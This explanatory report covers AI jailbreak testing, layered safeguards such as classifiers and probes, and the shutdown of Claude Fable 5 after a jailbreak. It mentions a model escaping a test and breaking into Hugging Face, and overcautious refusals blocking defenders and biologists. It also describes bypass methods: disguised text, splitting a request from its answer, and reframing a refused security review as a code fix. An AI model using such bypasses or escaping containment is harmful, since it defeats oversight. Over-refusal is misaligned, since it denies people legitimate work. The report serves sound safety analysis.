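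SpaceXAI had improved its biology safeguards since the previous version, Grok 4.3, on which the expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. That fits AISI's finding that safeguards improve where companies invest in them. FAR.AI argues that developers with weaker safeguards could catch up by adopting defences their competitors already use, and has drawn up a minimum standard on that basis.

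### No break found

FAR.AI found no working attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good news, but many could still exist. If a fraction f of the 100 million combinations worked on a model, 1,000 random draws would miss all of them with probability (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability stays above 5% until f reaches about 0.3%, or 300,000 combinations. The expert's 500 failed attacks make so large a number less likely, because they concentrated on techniques that tend to work, but they don't rule out working attacks.

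Grading errors may also have hidden some jailbreaks. An AI system graded the answers, and when people checked 600 of them, they found that it had marked 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones, including 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every biology attack's successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. It must have missed fewer with the strongest attacks, since ten met that threshold on Grok 4.3, but an attack that worked on 80% or 90% of the goals could easily have failed to qualify.

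A bigger limitation is that FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. It left out methods that query a model repeatedly and adjust the attack after each answer, because running them across so many goals would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the strongest defences.

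Tests with fixed attacks tend to make a model look more secure than it is. A developer can train a model and its filters until every attack on a public list fails, but an attacker can change a failed attack and try again. For example, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, days after its launch, and found no universal jailbreak, even for cyber. AISI's testers had found cyber jailbreaks for the same family of models in every round before launch. OpenAI may have fixed some of those weaknesses before FAR.AI's test, and AISI had better access. But AISI's testers could also adapt their attacks, as a serious attacker would.

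A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search, like the bug bounty on Fable 5, gives only a rough lower limit on the effort that attackers searching the same way would need to find one.

### Average and worst case

How secure a model looks also depends on how testers combine their results. Average robustness is how well a model resists a typical attack from some collection, while worst-case robustness is how well it resists the best attack available to a given attacker. If 999 attacks always fail and one always works, the average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who knows the working attack succeeds every time.

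Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly illustrates the gap between a safeguard's average and worst-case performance. Fewer than 2% of the random attacks qualified as universal jailbreaks, but finding one cost an estimated $278. Average performance is a fair guide to what happens when curious users try something once. The worst case matters more if a single success could do great harm, or if someone might publish the attack for others to copy. It is also much harder to measure, because nobody can try every attack, and the best one found so far shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

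Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the average chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Its attacks draw on public red-teaming competitions. The safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of attempts for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

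Gray Swan measures prompt injection by how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates aren't comparable with rates for a single attack. If the attacks were independent, 94.3% within 15 would correspond to about 17% per attack, and 2.3% to less than 0.2%. The ranking would stay the same, but a company choosing a model for an email agent needs to know how many malicious messages the agent will read.

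Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also does business with companies it rates. When it announced a funding round in May, Gray Swan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. These ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the evaluations, though they don't make the results wrong.

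### The effect of trying again

A 1.4% success rate is low for one attempt, but it gives a persistent attacker a high chance of succeeding eventually. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.986ⁿ, or about 19% for 15 attempts, 51% for 50 (which might take a person an afternoon) and 94% for 200.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the same average success rate can come from very different situations. If 1.4% of attack ideas always work on a model and the rest never do, someone who repeats one idea 50 times has only a 1.4% chance of success, while someone who tries 50 unrelated ideas has about a 51% chance. If instead one attacker in ten is skilled, with a 14% chance per attempt, and the others have no chance, the average is again 1.4%, but nearly all the skilled attackers will succeed within 50 attempts. An attacker who learns from each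 refusal does better over time, so the formula can also underestimate the danger.

Attackers' success varied widely in Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent the models 5.7 million messages, an average of over 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, achieved any, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill and the reuse of successful attacks probably explain much of the gap.

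A single successful attempt may not help an attacker much. Davies is most concerned about harmful projects that require many exchanges with a model. If a project needs 20 forbidden answers and each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, the attacker needs about 71 attempts per answer on average, or over 1,400 in all. An attacker with a universal jailbreak might need little more than 20. The extra attempts also give the developer far more chances to notice the attack.

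Account bans reduce the number of attempts. Suppose the developer closes an account after any failed attempt with a probability of 10%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a success before the ban is then

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − 0.1))

which is about 12% when p is 0.014, compared with 51% for 50 unhindered attempts. If the attacker opens five accounts in turn, the chance climbs back to about 49%. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get, for example because the developer checks identities or links accounts that belong to the same person. They also do little against someone who develops an attack on another model and finds that it works on this one at the first try.

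### A covert test on ordinary accounts

GAO's investigators worked in conditions closer to a real attacker's, because they used commercial accounts without telling the companies. In spring 2026 they tested the four most widely used platforms: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario involving a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid. GAO published the results on 18 November but withheld its prompts and did not say which platform produced each plan.

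All four platforms refused at first, but each supplied a terror plan after less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the plans largely viable after consulting experts and visiting sites. The safeguards worked much of the time. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that, according to one company, about a third of more than 300 prompts led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. The investigators still obtained plans, so safeguards that work on average can fail in the worst case.

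IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

The plans had flaws, which WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* also describes. One proposed a date with no event scheduled, and others misplaced roads or overlooked high walls. GAO did not test every instruction and changed some checks for safety reasons. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and couldn't support a comparison of the platforms.

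GAO established that determined people could get past the safeguards of four mass-market products within a day, but its test didn't measure uplift, meaning how much the models added to what an attacker could already do without them. To measure that, GAO would have needed to compare the investigators' plans and speed with those of a second group that worked on the same scenarios with a search engine but no chatbot. Anthropic raised this objection, and GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its investigation. The investigators also drew partly on outside sources and their own experience, so the finished plans aren't entirely the models' work.

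Those products have since changed. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all older than the models that did best in FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI told GAO that it had replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra generally refused more often and gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and replaying old requests tests only fixed attacks. When the original models refused, the investigators got past the refusals by trying something else, and they would presumably have done the same with Astra.

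## What do layered safeguards achieve, and what do they cost?

GAO's investigators kept trying after each refusal, and developers expect real attackers to do the same. Developers therefore rely on defence in depth, combining several imperfect safeguards so that one failure is not enough for an attack to succeed. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes this as the usual practice of the Forum's members. Layered safeguards stop many attacks that refusal training misses, but they also block harmless requests, especially from people who work in security and biology.

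### One request, several layers

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 for an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) that would open a hospital's patient database, and disguises the request as coursework.

A classifier checks the prompt. If it flags the request, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) instead of Fable 5. If the classifier misses the request, Fable 5 may still refuse because of its training. If Fable 5 starts to answer, a classifier checks the text as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a version that estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set level.

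An attacker who gets past the model's refusals has therefore beaten only one layer. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its strongest protections run separately from the model. That describes the design fairly, but once the model complies, only the classifiers are left to stop the attacker.

If the attacker gets the exploit, the other layers can only limit what happens next. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss. The company can investigate or close accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers on any new technique it finds. These measures shorten the time a jailbreak stays useful, which helps most against projects that need many answers.

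Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for business customers, points out that the 30-day data retention rule overrides earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept no data. Anthropic says it logs all human access, uses the data only for safety, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. A firm with strict confidentiality rules may still be unable to use the model.

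Layers can also fail because of ordinary software bugs. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, one apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### When layers multiply

If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If the same attacks defeat all three layers, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

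Even a partial overlap in what the layers miss can undo most of the benefit of layering. Suppose 5% of attacks use a disguise that no layer can detect, and each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but about 5% of attacks get past all three, 50 times as many as if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would hardly change this. Attackers look for shared blind spots, so the proportion of attacks that gets through tends to rise as they learn.

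Sharma and colleagues tested their layers together on a sample of prompts from determined users in a red-teaming programme, and the classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than refusal training did. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training cut this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the red-teamers had reworded their questions so heavily that many no longer asked for anything harmful.

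Each of the two classifiers checked only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past both by hiding the request from one and disguising the answer from the other. The Anthropic team replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about coded answers doesn't cover this kind of filter.

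Cunningham and colleagues also added a probe, which makes different mistakes from the external classifiers. A probe is a simple formula that uses the protected model's internal calculations to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and an external classifier agreed less than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with an external classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two external classifiers did together. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already done most of the calculation.

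Attackers who get past safeguards by disguising text may get worse answers from the model. On GPQA, the test of scientific reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly in normal use, but 49% under one attack that used disguised text and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

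### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request for how harmful it seems, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones (false positives). Almost all requests are harmless, so even a low false positive rate affects many people.

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones will block 95 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,000 blocked requests is harmful.

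Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold, so that the classifier catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests but flags 3% of harmless ones. It stops four more harmful requests but blocks another 200,000 harmless ones, or 50,000 for each harmful request stopped. Blocking that many would be ridiculous to stop a phishing email, but it might be reasonable to stop a step towards a pandemic, so developers have good reason to set different thresholds for different subjects.

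The same arithmetic makes it hard to ban people fairly. A developer that closed accounts after a single flag would ban roughly 1,000 innocent users for every attacker. Repeated flags are better evidence, but a professional who tests hospital networks for weaknesses will also trigger the classifier repeatedly.

Developers can reduce false positives by adding a second check. In the final version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe monitors all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, but the system flagged only 0.05% for refusal, so the probe can flag many harmless exchanges without causing many refusals.

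### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

The name comes from the "constitution" that Anthropic writes for each set of classifiers, a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of example requests and answers. Anthropic translates, rewords and disguises these examples, then trains the classifiers on them. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

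In the first large test, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would make the prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so few people would have wanted to use it.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase was small partly because the version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same method to the full range of weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about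 1.74%.

Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people attacked a public demonstration of the chemical-weapons version in February 2025. The system lasted five days. Over the next two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real product, because an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough and the company left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Both points are fair, though a real attacker would also have more than a week.

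Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in 2026. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
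| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute used for traffic on Claude Opus 4. It also reports 87% fewer refusals, but this compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, and two of their intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

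The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker, because it rests on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the oldest design, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The red-teamers also worked under somewhat different rules for different systems. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours, but outside experts had broken the preceding system with automated tools and a lot of effort.

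### What Fable 5 blocks

These tests concern weapons, which few customers need detailed help with. Cybersecurity is harder to safeguard because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, spreading malware | Block |
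| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-ins to test security, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

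Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited tasks, such as testing whether an attack would escape detection. It blocks help with these tasks because it thinks attackers gain much more from it than defenders do.

The last two categories overlap with the safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks to avoid missing harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A large margin catches some harmful requests that the classifier rates as fairly innocent. It also makes minor jailbreaks less useful, because getting only slightly past the classifier unlocks requests that were probably harmless anyway. The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July flags harmless coding requests even more often.

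At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. The effect varies widely between users. A novelist may never trigger the classifiers, but a professional who breaks into networks with their owners' permission will trigger them constantly, because Anthropic means to block that work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers route those tasks to Opus 4.8. Security customers therefore benefit little from the newer model's stronger cyber abilities.

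Biologists fared worse at first because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. People can now ask about lab results or homework, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that professional researchers can't yet rely on Fable 5.

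The biology update suggests that many of the original blocks resulted from a crude classifier and could be avoided with more work. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't say how many the new version misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a less cautious threshold.

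### The "safety penalty"

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, uses the term "safety penalty" for the way safeguards hinder defenders. When a model refuses to analyse malware, an analyst has to do it by hand, and during an attack the delay helps the attacker.

Talos's main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. When staff asked their usual cloud model to help investigate, it refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, delayed their response. Talos points out that Hugging Face had unusual expertise in running such models and that most organisations would have struggled to switch at all.

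Talos also argues that attackers avoid refusals. State-sponsored groups that lost access to frontier models moved to models they ran themselves, and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If so, defenders face refusals while attackers get similar help elsewhere. Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a less restricted model as a backup.

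Anthropic acknowledges this penalty. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expects fewer mistaken blocks over time. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that users had also complained about excessive blocking by earlier models. The company's main defence is that the realistic alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months until the biology classifier was more precise, which would have kept the model from everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Anthropic also offers less restricted versions to some vetted users.

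This is a good argument for launching with a wide margin but a weaker one for keeping it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it again chose a wide margin for cyber requests, citing the model's greater abilities. It reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but more frequent blocks than with Opus 5. If each new model is more dangerous than the last, the margin may stay wide even as the classifiers improve.

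Talos has a strong case where attackers can get equally good help from an open-weight model, because blocking a defender then protects nobody. Anthropic partly agrees, since it aims to allow searches for flaws that other models can already find, but its safety margin still blocks many of these requests. It also lists taking malware apart as benign use, so the kind of refusal Talos complains about would count as a mistake. But where Fable 5 can do something that open-weight models can't, a block does deny attackers that capability. Talos gives no figures on how often any model refuses legitimate security work, and the Hugging Face case is only one incident.

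### When the weights are public

Nearly all of these layers run on the developer's computers. If the person who wants to break into the hospital database downloads an open-weight model instead, he can run it without the classifiers, including any better ones the developer trains later. He has no account for the developer to watch or close, and no company keeps a record of his requests.

Only the safeguards the developer built into the weights remain. Talos describes abliteration, a technique that removes a model's safety training, but notes that attackers can often just choose a model that doesn't refuse them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on a small amount of data may restore dangerous knowledge that was removed after training. Keeping that knowledge out from the start held up better in O'Brien and colleagues' tests on biology.

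Fable 5 shows how much protection can depend on layers outside the model. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected partners. Anyone who obtained those weights could run the model without Fable 5's classifiers, with what Anthropic called the strongest cyber capabilities of any model at its launch.

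## Why was Claude Fable 5 taken offline over a jailbreak, and how did it return?

Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. US officials had reason to worry, because those safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. The government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a fix for the technique Amazon had found, although Anthropic still expected people to find others.

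### A launch with a published warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June, alongside the restricted Mythos 5. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that "Releasing a model this capable comes with risks" and warned that people would find jailbreaks.

Anthropic already knew of some jailbreaks from tests before launch, which SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on the final version, and the model complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, put Fable 5's safeguards on the weaker Opus 4.8 and after five days got that model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Anthropic said this test used an earlier version of the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak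 against the final version, though Anthropic says no tester found a universal one.

Anthropic said the US government had helped with the testing. An official later complained to reporters that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, and Anthropic had said so publicly.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what is publicly known about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. In her account, summarised in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known security flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers did some manual work to turn its answers into scripts that tested the fixes. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could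 use the same answers to learn where the flaws were.

Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" in an interview with The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. She also said Anthropic wasn't paying her. Her description is a little generous, because Fable 5 refused the direct request and the researchers got round the refusal. But she has a good point about the content of the answers, since programmers routinely ask models to repair code.

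In its post on the model's return, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a detail missing from its 12 June statement. The company then tested other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

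If those results are right, the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers almost nothing new. The results come from Anthropic's own tests, but others could easily check them. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves* reports that independent researchers who analysed the report similarly concluded that Amazon's researchers hadn't fully jailbroken the model or used it to write what a cyberattack would need.

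The comparison is limited, however, because Amazon's researchers used code with known flaws that weaker models can also find. They couldn't show whether the same technique would make Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" fairly describes the researchers' results. Finding out what a determined attacker could get would require testing the technique on much harder code.

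### From a phone call to a shutdown

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the government's involvement to a call on Thursday, 11 June. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was talking to White House officials about something else when he mentioned the jailbreak. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company.

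Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning to warn them. On Friday afternoon officials told Anthropic to take the models down, and when it didn't, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

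Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered foreign customers everywhere and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

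Formally, Americans could have kept using Fable 5. But according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is accurate, the government meant to shut the models down and used a rule about foreigners to do it.

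### Two accounts

Anthropic and the administration agree on the sequence of events but disagree about who was unreasonable. Much of the argument reached the public through anonymous sources.

| Question | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the launch? | Anthropic says it received explicit approval. | Unnamed officials say Anthropic failed to honour a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. |
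| How serious was the jailbreak? | Anthropic says publicly that it was narrow and that weaker models could do the same. | Unnamed officials call it a national security risk and say the National Security Agency (NSA) verified it. |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | An unnamed source says 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. | An unnamed official says the government begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. |
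| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | An unnamed source says it didn't. | David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, says publicly that it put its product ahead of safety. |

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the launch. A source close to the company had told Axios only that the government knew the release date and didn't object, which is a weaker claim. Neither account is backed by a published document. Officials have a better-documented point about timing. President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, and The Decoder points out that Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later without waiting for the government to set up the clearinghouse that could have reviewed it. But the order was voluntary, so Anthropic broke no rule by going ahead.

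The two versions of Friday may both be true. The source close to Anthropic dates the 90-minute deadline to a 1 p.m. call, over four hours before the letter arrived, which leaves time for both an ultimatum and a long argument. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), Sacks complained that "Anthropic prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic did choose not to take the model down when officials asked, but the company says it had received only verbal evidence of a minor problem.

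We Got This Covered, citing Politico, reports that an unnamed senior White House official said NSA experts had verified Amazon's findings. This is less important than it sounds, because Anthropic doesn't dispute that the technique worked. It would matter if the NSA's experts had got more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did, but the official didn't say they had.

Officials and Anthropic also assessed the risk differently. Anthropic looked at the jailbreak's output, which other public models could also produce. An administration official told Axios that those other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't reach the level set by Mythos. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is worse than the same gap in GPT-5.5's, because an attacker who widened it would gain access to more dangerous capabilities.

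Anthropic had given officials reasons to think so. Nicholas Carlini, one of its best-known security researchers, wrote to colleagues in March that Mythos was the first model able to find and exploit flaws at scale and that the company shouldn't release it yet. Amodei had said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death" if someone got past the safeguards in science and biology. Some of the government's alarm seems to have come from its own tests of Mythos. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) reports a claim to that effect in Senate testimony. The claim is second-hand and concerns the model's abilities, not the strength of Fable 5's safeguards.

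The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond the 111 the administration had approved, and that officials suspected one of the additional organisations, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Washington Examiner attributes the controls to suspicions about a China-linked group, while the other reports give the Amazon finding as the trigger.

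### Did officials demand a model that nobody could jailbreak?

Herrera and Nolan say press accounts reported that officials were insisting on guardrails for Fable 5 that can't be bypassed. This demand made the case famous, but other officials described quite different conditions.

One told Axios on the day of the shutdown that the models had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could have done little to meet that condition. Sacks wrote publicly that weekend that the problem, "while serious, should be easily resolved", a description that wouldn't fit the task of making a language model impossible to jailbreak. According to Hindustan Times, some officials wanted Anthropic to admit that it could have handled the launch and its communication with the White House better. A source familiar with the administration's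 thinking told Axios that if the models couldn't be made jailbreak-proof, an "attitude fix" might be enough.

The strictest of these should not be treated as settled government policy. Some officials may have wanted perfect safeguards without knowing that nobody can provide them, and others apparently wanted a patch, a delay or an apology.

Anthropic objected to the strictest version of the rule, under which any narrow jailbreak would justify a recall. It said that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The evidence supports this, since the UK's AI Security Institute has broken every system whose safeguards it tested. But the argument is weaker against the rule described by the official Axios quoted, which covers only models at or above Mythos's level. That rule would stop only the most capable releases, at least until other models caught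 up. Techzine reports that OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 models back from the public and chose a staggered release, apparently because of what had happened to Fable 5.

### The security experts' letter

On Sunday, 14 June, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published a letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The letter was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories included Moussouris, some academics, and staff of Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos.

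They argued, in a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They said that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could review code for security flaws in much the same way. They added that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security people had joked about them on launch day. They also warned that Chinese models were improving fast, so American defenders would lose ground if they had to work with weaker tools.

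The letter is strong evidence on the Amazon finding, because many of its signatories know this kind of work well and are employed by companies that compete with Anthropic or have no stake in it. The signatories are less convincing when they claim that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model, and Kahn adds that Mythos was the first to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. The signatories didn't need this claim, because even if Mythos is much better than its rivals, Amazon's researchers hadn't shown that they could access the capabilities that make it better.

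Losing Fable 5 also hurt defenders less than the letter implies, because the model already sent many cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. The partners who used Mythos 5 to secure their own software lost much more.

### Eighteen days of talks

Talks began at once. On Saturday, according to Quartz (2026), Lutnick and Cairncross represented the government, and co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic. By Sunday, senior technical staff had reached Washington, including Carlini, who now argued that releasing Fable 5 was safer than withholding it. The first round ended on Tuesday, 16 June, with the controls still in place. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a way to judge how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

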